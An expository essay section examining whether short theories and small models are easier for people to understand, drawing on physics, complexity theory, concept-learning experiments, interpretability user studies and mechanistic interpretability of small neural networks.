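Higher powers of $h$ describe interactions among more gravitons. In general relativity $h$ has ten components, and their subscripts can combine in many ways, so the number of terms grows quickly with each power. But $G$ and $\Lambda$ determine the coefficient of every term, so the theory has no additional parameters. A particle physicist who calculated with this series would probably not call the theory short.

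More seriously, the one-line equation may be incomplete. Strassler points out that the quantum effects of electrons and other particles must change it, just as they change Maxwell's equations for light. In string theory, a candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, the left side of the equation has infinitely many terms, each with its own parameter.

Hilbert's derivation gives an idea of what such terms look like. He started from the Ricci scalar $R$ alone. A longer theory would start from something like

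$$R - 2\Lambda + a\,R^2 + b\,R_{\mu\nu}R^{\mu\nu} + \dots$$

where $a$, $b$ and the coefficients that follow are further constants. Such terms generally bring in higher derivatives of the metric, so Lovelock's conditions exclude them.

These terms matter only where spacetime is very strongly curved. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are about as large as the square of the Planck length, the distance of $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres at which physicists expect quantum gravity to become important. Near the horizon of a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the extra terms would change the equation by less than one part in $10^{70}$, which no experiment could detect.

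Strassler concludes that Einstein's equation might be simple only because gravity around us is weak. Similarly, a short enough piece of any smooth curve looks like a straight line. Two numbers can describe that piece well even if the whole curve is complicated.

String theory also shows how much a parameter count can differ from a description length. Strassler writes that the theory should in principle allow physicists to calculate all but one of its infinitely many parameters. If so, a short set of rules would generate an endless equation. However, the calculation requires knowing which of the theory's vast number of possible universes we live in, so a full description would have to include that too. String theory remains unconfirmed, so this is an illustration rather than a finding about gravity.

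### The smallest circuit for a task

Even if we could settle on a language and find the shortest description of something, that description might still be impossible to understand. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow made this argument in a blog post, *Understanding Machine Learning* (2017), using the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different.

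Fortnow argued that if P and NP were the same, a computer could find the smallest possible circuit for a task such as planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities, but people would have "no clue why that circuit works". He had earlier written that learning would become easy because we could find the smallest program consistent with the data, as quoted in a newsgroup post by cplxphil (2009), *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem*. The smallest program could therefore predict very well without helping people understand why it works.

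There is a mathematical reason to expect shortest programs to be hard to read. If $p$ is the shortest program for some result, it cannot have a much shorter description, because generating $p$ from that description and then running it would be a shorter way to get the result. A shortest program therefore has almost no repetition or pattern. Readable programs have a lot of both, since programmers reuse familiar structures and keep separate tasks in separate parts. If people understand things by compressing them, as Wilkenfeld suggests, they have nothing more to compress in a shortest program. The lack of pattern hardly matters in a single line of tensor notation, but it would matter in a circuit with a million components.

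Programmers can test whether a positive whole number $x$ is a power of two by writing $x$ and $x-1$ in binary and comparing them digit by digit. If they never both have a 1 in the same place, $x$ is a power of two. For 8, the two numbers are 1000 and 0111, which have no 1 in common. For 12, they are 1100 and 1011, which both start with 1. The test is very short, but most people seeing it for the first time would not know why it works.

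Subtracting 1 from a binary number turns its last 1 into a 0 and changes only the digits after it, so any earlier 1 appears in both numbers. The two numbers therefore have no 1 in the same position only if the original has a single 1, which makes it a power of two.

The computer scientist Ryan Williams made this kind of reply to Fortnow. If P equalled NP, a computer could also find the shortest proof that the smallest circuit did what its user wanted, or the shortest proof of any other true claim about it. People might not be able to follow the proof, but software could check it for them. Williams added that a computer could find a short, understandable explanation of the circuit if one existed. Another reader objected that even the shortest proof might be too long to be feasible, and Williams agreed.

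Fortnow largely accepted the reply in *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), writing that we might not understand how the circuit works but could answer any question about it. He then suggested that people could similarly ask powerful learning systems to explain themselves. Google Translate had used male pronouns when translating a Hungarian obituary of the mathematician Vera Sós for him. ChatGPT used female ones and, when he asked why, answered that Vera is a woman's name.

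A reader asked Fortnow how he knew this was a real explanation and not just more plausible text, and he admitted some circularity. A proof checked by software avoids this problem because no one has to trust the system that produced it. But unless the proof is short enough for a person to follow, it shows only that the circuit works.

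## Whether people understand smaller models better

Researchers can compare a rule with two conditions to a rule with eight by giving people both and seeing which one they handle better, so choosing between them doesn't require an argument about circuits with a million components. Psychologists ran this kind of test with categories long before anyone ran it with predictive models, and their results are the best evidence that shorter rules are easier for people to handle.

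### Learning categories from examples

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) showed people pictures of imaginary amoebas whose nuclei differed in features such as size, shape and shading. Each feature had two possible values. For 10 to 20 seconds, participants saw all the possible amoebas at once, sorted into members and non-members of a species. They then saw the amoebas one at a time, in random order, and had to say which were members.

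Three features give eight possible amoebas. An easy species might contain the four with small nuclei. A hard one might contain these four:

- small, clear and angular
- small, shaded and round
- large, clear and round
- large, shaded and angular

Feldman measured a species' complexity by finding the shortest formula that picks out its members using only "and", "or" and "not", and counting how many times that formula mentions a feature. The formula for the easy species is "not large", which has length 1. The hard species consists of large members that are either shaded or round but not both, and members that are not large and are either both shaded and round or neither. Its formula has length 10, only slightly shorter than a list of the four members, which has length 12.

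Feldman tested 41 kinds of category on 215 people. They made more mistakes when the formula was longer, and fewer when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, the two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy. Feldman concluded that the more people can compress a category, the better they learn it, which is close to Wilkenfeld's account of understanding. Fass and Feldman (2002) found in *Categorization Under Complexity* that minimum description length also accounted well for how people learn regular and irregular categories that vary along two dimensions. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the amoeba experiments, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would generalise beyond such a restricted domain.

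Other psychologists then noticed that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest. He had used approximate methods because finding the shortest formula can take a computer impractically long. For one species, his formula amounts to "either not large and not both shaded and round, or large, round and not shaded", which has length 6. But "neither large nor round, or round but not shaded" describes the same four amoebas and has length 4.

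The table shows how much this matters for the six kinds of category with three features and four members. Psychologists have known since 1961 how hard people find them. The corrected lengths and the counts of mental models come from Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's 2013 review, *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*.

| Kind of category | How hard people find it | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Mental models |
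|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | Second easiest | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | In between | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | In between | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| V | In between | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | Hardest | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty exactly. The corrected lengths make kinds II and III equally complex, although people find III harder, and they fit his full set of data much less well. As with physical theories, the length also depends on the language. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to allow only "and", "or" and "not". If a formula may also use "one or the other but not both", the length of the hard species falls from 10 to 3. In English, its members are the amoebas that have an even number of the features large, shaded and round.

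Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer to count mental models, the separate possibilities a person must keep in mind. A learner can merge two members if they differ only in a feature that doesn't affect membership. The four members of the easy species merge into one possibility, "small", while none of the hard species' members merge. This count explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, against about 50% for Feldman's own newer measure, which they call a slight edge. The count also gives II and III the same score. Merging members is a kind of compression too, so the dispute is mostly over which compressed form people use.

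People do not seem to use the shortest formula. When participants had to work out how three switches controlled a light, only 2% of their descriptions were minimal in Feldman's sense. Many used ideas that his formulas lack, such as two switches being "in the same position". Every theory predicted that one of the rules would be hard, but participants found it easy because they noticed that the light came on when the switches were all on or all off. So although compressible categories are easier to learn, which categories are compressible depends on the ideas the learner already has.

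### Simulating, following and correcting a model

Many researchers who build predictive models assume that the size of a model has a similar effect. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes smaller explanations as generally easier to understand. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) measure a linear model's interpretability by its number of non-zero coefficients and a decision tree's by its number of nodes. They use these counts because human evaluations are subjective and hard to standardise, and they describe the counts as bounds on the mental effort a reader needs.

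*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported mixed results from an early and unusually large test of this assumption. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the model looked.

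The two-feature model, in dollars, was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

One task was to guess the model's prediction, which tests what Lipton calls simulatability. People who could see this formula did best. People who could see all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none. Having few features helped much more when people could see the coefficients.

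The study also measured how closely people followed the model when they made their own estimates. On average they were less accurate than the model, so they would have done better to copy it. But people with the visible two-feature model did not follow it significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature one.

A third experiment measured this differently, by asking people for an estimate before and after they saw the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction. Again there was no significant difference. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the small visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not act on that confidence. The second experiment, which used lower prices, found no significant difference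 in confidence.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. A sensible person would lower that estimate. The most surprising result was that people who could see the coefficients lowered it less than people who could not, and the same thing happened in the second experiment. The number of features made no clear difference.

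Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the numbers overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before seeing any model, visible coefficients did no harm. The fourth experiment tested the researchers' suspicion by warning some participants that the apartment was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when they had no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

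This seems to contradict Rowan and Doostan's example of the engineer who looks at a short formula for a loaded beam and sees where it must go wrong. But the researchers found a fault in their own model the same way. They chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the bathroom coefficient that the model would give absurd prices, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the short formula helped them look for its faults, though it distracted people who were trying to price an apartment.

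These experiments used a single pair of linear models, and participants may have distrusted a model that ignored six of the eight facts in front of them. Still, the results make it hard to treat interpretability as one quantity. Participants found the small, visible model the easiest to simulate, but they were no more persuaded by it than by a large hidden one, and they had more trouble correcting its mistakes.

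### The length of an explanation

A model can also come with an explanation in the form of a list of rules, which researchers can lengthen or shorten. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports six experiments of this kind. Adding lines, introducing new concepts and repeating terms all made people slower. Extra lines slowed them most, while repeated terms had a subtler effect. People's accuracy changed much less than their speed. They were also less satisfied with the more complex explanations.

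Counting only wrong answers would therefore miss most of the benefit of a short explanation. Whether that benefit matters depends on the situation. A doctor with two minutes per patient might give up on an explanation that a participant in an experiment would read to the end.

Naming a recurring combination of conditions makes an explanation shorter but gives the reader another idea to process, as the closely related *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) points out. In the 2018 experiments, people consistently took longer when new concepts were defined explicitly than when long clauses left them implicit, contrary to the hypothesis that definitions would save time.

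Symbols such as $G_{\mu\nu}$ shorten Einstein's equation in the same way, but someone who has worked with them for years presumably no longer has this difficulty. The participants had only just encountered their new concepts, so the experiments measured the difficulty a definition adds before practice could reduce it.

### Choosing the more accurate model

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), Dinu, Bigham and Kolter directly tested the claim that simpler models are more interpretable, in an experiment with 796 people recruited online. In each of ten rounds, participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and had to choose the one that would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both had to predict prices in New York, so the New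 York model was the right answer.

The explanations were charts of 1 to 19 bars showing how much each feature mattered. Some charts showed the weights of a linear model fitted by ridge or lasso regression. Others used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a more complex model's prediction. One group of participants saw bars of random length as a placebo.

The number of features had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. On the scale of the statistical model, the estimated effect of an extra feature was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, and most groups were not far above that:

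| Explanation | Original 19 features | With eight more features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge regression, which Dinu and colleagues consider the simplest of these methods, did best on the original data and worst when the data had eight more features. Even with random bars, accuracy on the larger set was 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the instructions and picked whichever model displayed the smaller error, which happened to be the right choice in six cases out of ten.

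This makes the experiment better evidence against the charts than against small models, because the number of bars could hardly matter if people learned little from any of the charts. The result is also consistent with the finding that people can simulate a small visible model more accurately, since a person could be good at guessing a model's output but bad at judging whether it will be right. Dinu and colleagues conclude that being easy to simulate may be a poor stand-in for being interpretable.

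### Predicting complex algorithms

More recent work has looked for properties other than size that make a model easy to understand. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people to predict how 25 algorithms would order political posts in a social media feed. About 50 people saw each algorithm. Participants weren't told how the algorithm worked. They looked at a feed it had ordered, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

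Some of the algorithms were simple counts, such as the number of likes or first-person pronouns. Others used large neural networks, for example to rate how well written or how toxic a post was. Popowski and colleagues predicted that complexity would matter less than three other properties: whether the concept behind the algorithm comes easily to mind, whether it forms a single idea, and whether the algorithm applies it as the person would.

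People predicted algorithms with all three properties correctly 85% of the time, and the others 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Even the least predictable algorithm with all three properties reached 79.6%, while the most predictable of the others reached 61.6%. People's predictions were therefore much more accurate for a neural network that rated writing quality than for a program that counted pronouns. Popowski and colleagues compare this to how people can predict much of gravity's behaviour without fully understanding general relativity.

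This is strong evidence that people can foresee what a model will do without being able to follow its calculations. It is weaker evidence about simple rules. Participants found the pronoun counter hard to predict because they did not know that they should count pronouns, and they could have applied the rule easily if somebody had told them what it was. Those who described their algorithm exactly right made correct predictions 97.5% of the time. A textbook on general relativity, by contrast, gives readers the law and leaves them to work out the consequences.

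One of the three properties is also close to what the experiment measured. If an algorithm applies a concept as a person would, that person can predict it almost by definition. Popowski and colleagues removed this property from some algorithms by adding random noise, which would make any algorithm harder to predict.

Some participants also predicted accurately with the wrong idea of how an algorithm worked. One reached 87% by putting the shorter post first, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others predicted the pronoun counter almost perfectly by ranking posts of a certain age lower, because age happened to correlate with pronoun use in that set of posts. Their rule would presumably have failed on other posts. De Regt and Dieks recommend testing whether people can foresee results, and such a test works best on new cases where these coincidences don't hold.

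Other recent studies also focus on what a model's parts mean to its readers. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) assume that people cannot interpret an explanation if they do not understand its features. They collected ratings of how understandable each feature was, then chose a model's features based on both those ratings and accuracy. A later study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), suggests that people generally understood explanations built this way better, though its sample was small and the explanations it compared shared some features.

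People seem to like simplicity. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 participants compared pairs of solutions to an optimisation problem and tended to prefer the simpler one on all three measures of complexity. But the measured differences between the solutions explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices. Preference is also weak evidence of understanding, since some people trusted the small apartment model but did not follow it.

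*Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, found that a model's explanation can get a good computer-calculated score for simplicity even when people find the case it explains hard to label. Simple explanations also did not necessarily match the reasons people would give. Someone who relied on the score might mistake a difficult decision for an easy one.

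### Short experiments and theories that take years

Feldman's participants had at most 20 seconds to study a category, and Popowski and colleagues paid people for about 20 minutes, while a physics student spends years on the mathematics of general relativity. Most participants in the model experiments were also members of the public with no special training. They were appropriate for studying social media feeds, but we can learn little about specialists from them.

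Training can change what counts as simple. Popowski and colleagues cite a classic study in which expert chess players could reconstruct a board they had seen only briefly because they recognised familiar groups of pieces, while beginners might have to memorise the pieces one at a time. Short experiments mostly hold this kind of skill constant, so they can show that one model is harder than another for people with a given background, but not whether the difference would remain after a year of practice. The classroom studies of general relativity followed learners for longer, but they did not compare theories of different sizes.

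A larger gap is that almost none of these tasks used rules whose consequences were hard to derive. Once someone knows the rule for a species of amoeba, classifying a new one takes a moment. Calculating the price of an apartment under the two-feature model takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. No task was as hard as working out what general relativity implies at the Schwarzschild radius, which physicists disputed for a long time. The experiments therefore support the view that, when a rule's consequences are easy to derive, shorter rules are easier to learn and apply.

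An experiment on the harder case would need rules of the same length whose consequences are harder to predict for some than for others. Cellular automata of the same type as Rule 110 would work, since their rules are all equally long. One group could learn Rule 110, and another could learn a rule under which a cell turns black whenever it or a neighbour is black. Both groups would see a starting row and try to predict the pattern 50 steps later. The second group would soon notice that black spreads by one cell in each direction at each step and fills every gap. If the first group did much worse even after weeks of practice, the length of the rule could not explain the difference.

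## Whether small neural networks are easier to explain

Very small neural networks raise the same question in machine learning. A researcher can print all the weights of such a network on a page or two and state its task in a sentence. If having few parameters made a model interpretable, these networks should be easy to explain.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that it mostly could not explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and all were trained on simple tasks. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but they did not fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

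### Finding the second-largest number

Both of these networks read a list of numbers, one at a time, and then give the position of the second-largest. Between numbers, the network keeps a short list of values called its hidden state, $h$, which it updates by the rule

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number the network has just read, $W^{hh}$ and $W^{hi}$ are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. After the last number, another table of weights turns the hidden state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with $d$ hidden values that reads $n$ numbers has $d + d^2 + nd$ weights.

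The smallest version reads two numbers and has 10 weights. ARC built a perfect one by hand, using only the weights 1 and −1. It subtracts one number from the other and picks a position based on the sign of the result. For example, if it reads 3 and then 5, its hidden state is $(3, 0)$ after the first number. The next step gives $(5-3,\ 3-5) = (2, -2)$, which ReLU turns into $(2, 0)$. The scores are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first position, where the 3 was.

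The trained network with 10 weights does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off, so it makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists. ARC calculated this error rate from the weights, without testing the network on examples. For ARC, explaining a network means making this kind of calculation, which shows from the network's structure why it performs as well as it does. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and checked them one by one. Within each region, the network follows a simple linear formula.

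This method works badly for longer lists because the number of regions grows exponentially. The list of checks would soon take more bits to write down than the weights, and ARC would not count that as understanding. The researchers saved work on the 32-weight network, which takes three numbers as input, by using approximate symmetries between regions. They had to look for the meaning of individual hidden values instead in the 432-weight network, which takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

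They found a meaning for five of the 16 values. One is approximately the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Another is the amount by which the most recent number raised that maximum. The other three compare the most recent number with a maximum, and two of those maxima exclude one earlier number.

For this task, it is useful to take the maximum of the list with one number left out. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, which is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build another network by hand, which calculates all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time. It has 22 hidden values, so by the formula above it has 726 weights, including zeros. It is larger than the trained network, but also more accurate and much easier to explain.

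ARC could not match most of the trained network's hidden values to those of the handmade network. Most of the remaining 11 values have too many strong connections to separate, and the errors in the approximations grow as the analysis reaches more complex values.

Readers of the post have since made progress. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader reproduced four of the hidden values almost exactly from the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another reader in the same discussion found that the network is always right if every number except the two largest is set to zero, and that disabling almost any hidden value does serious damage. Somebody then asked whether this analysis could produce what ARC wanted, an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights.

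ARC's standard is very demanding, and the researchers say that "interpretability" may not be the right word for their approach. The network with 432 weights does fairly well by Lipton's test of simulatability. A patient person could work through one of its answers by hand in a day or so, using fewer than 3,000 multiplications, but would still not know why the network's answers are usually right.

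### Addition on a clock

Researchers have a better explanation of a network about 500 times as large. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in large language models, to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The dimensions they report imply that it has about 227,000 weights.

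Nanda and colleagues trained a small neural network to add numbers, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. They then worked out how the finished network adds.

Its method is similar to reading a clock. On a clock with 12 hours, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are 0.5 and −0.866 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. It then combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

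$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = 0.866$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = 0.5$$

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.866, and 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

With 113 numbers around one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so they would be hard to tell apart. The network separates them by using five circles at once. Instead of moving a number one place, adding 1 moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places, depending on the circle. If all five scores count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

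Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing the five circles made it no better than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its middle layer with short formulas made of sines and cosines. Its accuracy didn't change, and its loss, a measure of error that also accounts for confidence, rose by only 3%.

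Similar networks can learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. In some transformers, they held constant the attention mechanism, which normally adjusts how much the network draws on each input. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but they found the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

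On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre, 15 degrees clockwise from 12. The midpoint of 9 and 4, which also add up to 1 o'clock, is on the same line, on the other side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because the lines divide the circle into slices.

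Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot distinguish some pairs of numbers that have different sums. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different spacings. The network that Zhong and colleagues studied was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both methods are versions of one general method. Each neuron narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and combining several groups leaves only the right one. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar with approximate groups, which is why the method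 also works when the modulus is prime. So whether two of these networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the explanation is, and we can't tell by counting their weights.

Simplifying the weights did not help either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes networks that learned modular addition with weights limited to two or three values. Each weight takes one or two bits instead of the usual 16 or 32, so the network has a much shorter description. These networks tended to learn algorithms similar to those of ordinary networks, but they were no easier to interpret despite their shorter descriptions, and they seemed harder because they were noisier. This evidence comes from a single toy task.

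The table compares the networks discussed so far.

| Network | Weights | Task | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 10 | Second-largest of 2 numbers | Complete by ARC's standard |
| Trained | 32 | Second-largest of 3 numbers | More or less complete |
| Trained | 432 | Second-largest of 10 numbers | Partial |
| Built by hand | 726 | Second-largest of 10 numbers | Known from its design |
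| Trained | About 227,000 | Addition with remainder, divisor 113 | Main algorithm known and tested |

The explanation in the last row doesn't meet ARC's standard, because Nanda and colleagues confirmed it by experiment rather than deducing the network's accuracy from its weights. But the different standard is probably not the only reason the larger network was easier to explain. Nearly all its neurons do the same kind of thing on one of five circles, so a person who understands one circle understands most of the network. ARC found no such repetition in the network with 432 weights.

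It also helped that mathematicians had long known the trigonometric identities involved, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise them. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that other kinds of modular arithmetic would be harder to analyse exactly, because some have no known formula of this kind. This fits Rowan and Doostan's view that people interpret a model by relating it to what they already know.

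### Networks with most weights set to zero

The best evidence that smaller networks are easier to explain comes from an OpenAI study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

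The researchers then gave the networks 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense network that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of text with the right quotation mark. Python allows single or double quotes, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. The attention mechanism then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the network predicts the closing mark.

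Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the network to leave out a bracket, and a test confirmed this. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had understood this part of the network by de Regt and Dieks's criterion, since they could foresee how it would fail.

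The sparse networks, however, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero without changing a network's total size, its circuits became smaller but its predictions became worse. They also struggled to keep circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

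One result counts against using the total number of parameters as a measure. When Gao and colleagues made a network larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, its circuits became smaller and its predictions improved. The larger network also has a slightly longer description, because specifying the positions of the non-zero weights takes more bits when there are more possible positions. Each neuron had fewer connections, which seems to have mattered more than the total number of parameters.

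These results are partly circular, because Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of connections in a circuit. They acknowledge that this measure doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. They also explained three circuits in ordinary language, spending about a day on each, but chose those three because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tried to explain weights one at a time and found explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers, far more than in dense ones.

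### A hundred lines of code and millions of weights

A neural network also has a short description that doesn't include its weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Their students understand the code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

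The code that trains a network is much simpler than the trained network, just as Einstein's equation is much simpler than a merger of two black holes. But the equation and a few facts about the two black holes are enough to calculate the merger. The code does not determine the weights without the training images, and there may be millions of them. A fair description of the trained network would have to include either the weights or the images, so it would be long.

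Lillicrap and Kording think the world itself is the reason. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to reduce to rules, because much of what people know about them is a collection of unrelated facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, and nobody could work this out from a general principle.

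Lillicrap and Kording conclude that a network that copes with such a world probably has no short description. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording therefore consider compactness necessary for understanding, at least so far, but not sufficient.

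They also suggest that a useful explanation of a trained network would let people write an equally good network directly, without training it. ARC has written such a network by hand for finding the second-largest number in a list of ten. The handmade network shows that ARC understands the task, but it doesn't explain the trained network, which may do the task differently.

### What labels add

Some models look easy to understand because their parts have names. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, describes a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics does not use these words, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep and then the next day's work. If we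 replaced the words with random letters, the model would make the same calculations, but nobody could tell what it was about.

Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. A researcher does this for a neural network by finding a neuron that responds only to trees. Reading the word "tree" in a diagram isn't enough, because the label could be wrong. Wentworth thinks it may even be lucky that neural networks come without labels, since labels could mislead people into thinking they understand the networks.

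Rowan and Doostan's beam formula also became harder to interpret when its symbols stood for something else. The label "time" for Schwarzschild's $t$ is misleading.

One reader replied to Wentworth that the title of his post is too strong. If a causal model needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the causal model is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model would be interpretable. The reader thinks that causal models usually look clear because people use them for small problems, and that one large enough to match human intelligence would have billions of unlabelled parts.

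ARC's networks are a partial test of this reply, since their hidden values have no labels. The networks with 10 and 32 weights were easier to explain than the one with 432, which fits the reply. But the lists also became longer, from two numbers to three to ten, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network's size from the effect of its task's difficulty.

Another reader of Wentworth's post suggested that a model can be small only when people already understand the process well enough to restrict the model, as in physics experiments, or when the data are too noisy to make a more detailed model worth fitting. In the first case, the small model is partly a result of understanding, so the two would appear together even if smallness did little to produce understanding.

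### Whether the difficulty comes from the task

People who worry about AI often complain that large networks consist of "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of weights that nobody can read. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) argues that any model that predicted human writing as well as the large language model GPT-4 would be hard to understand, whatever it was made of, because it would have to represent an enormous amount about the world.

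The argument came up again in 2025 with the example that car tyres are usually black except when they are muddy. If programmers wrote every such fact into a program by hand, it would be too long for anyone to read, and if the program learned the facts instead, they would still be in what it had learned. Even reducing a model from 175 billion weights to 175,000 would not solve the problem, because an adult knows about 20,000 words, which leaves fewer than nine weights per word.

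This is a good explanation of why a model that knows a lot has to be large. But it doesn't explain why ARC's network with 432 weights is hard to understand, since finding the second-largest number in a list requires no factual knowledge. The handmade network does the same task more accurately and has a clear explanation, so the difficulty must come largely from the arrangement of weights that training produced.

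Gao and colleagues provide similar evidence from a more complicated task. Their sparse and dense networks were both trained on Python code and predicted it equally well, but the circuits in the dense ones were 16 times larger. If the task alone determined how complicated a network had to be, the circuits should have been about the same size.

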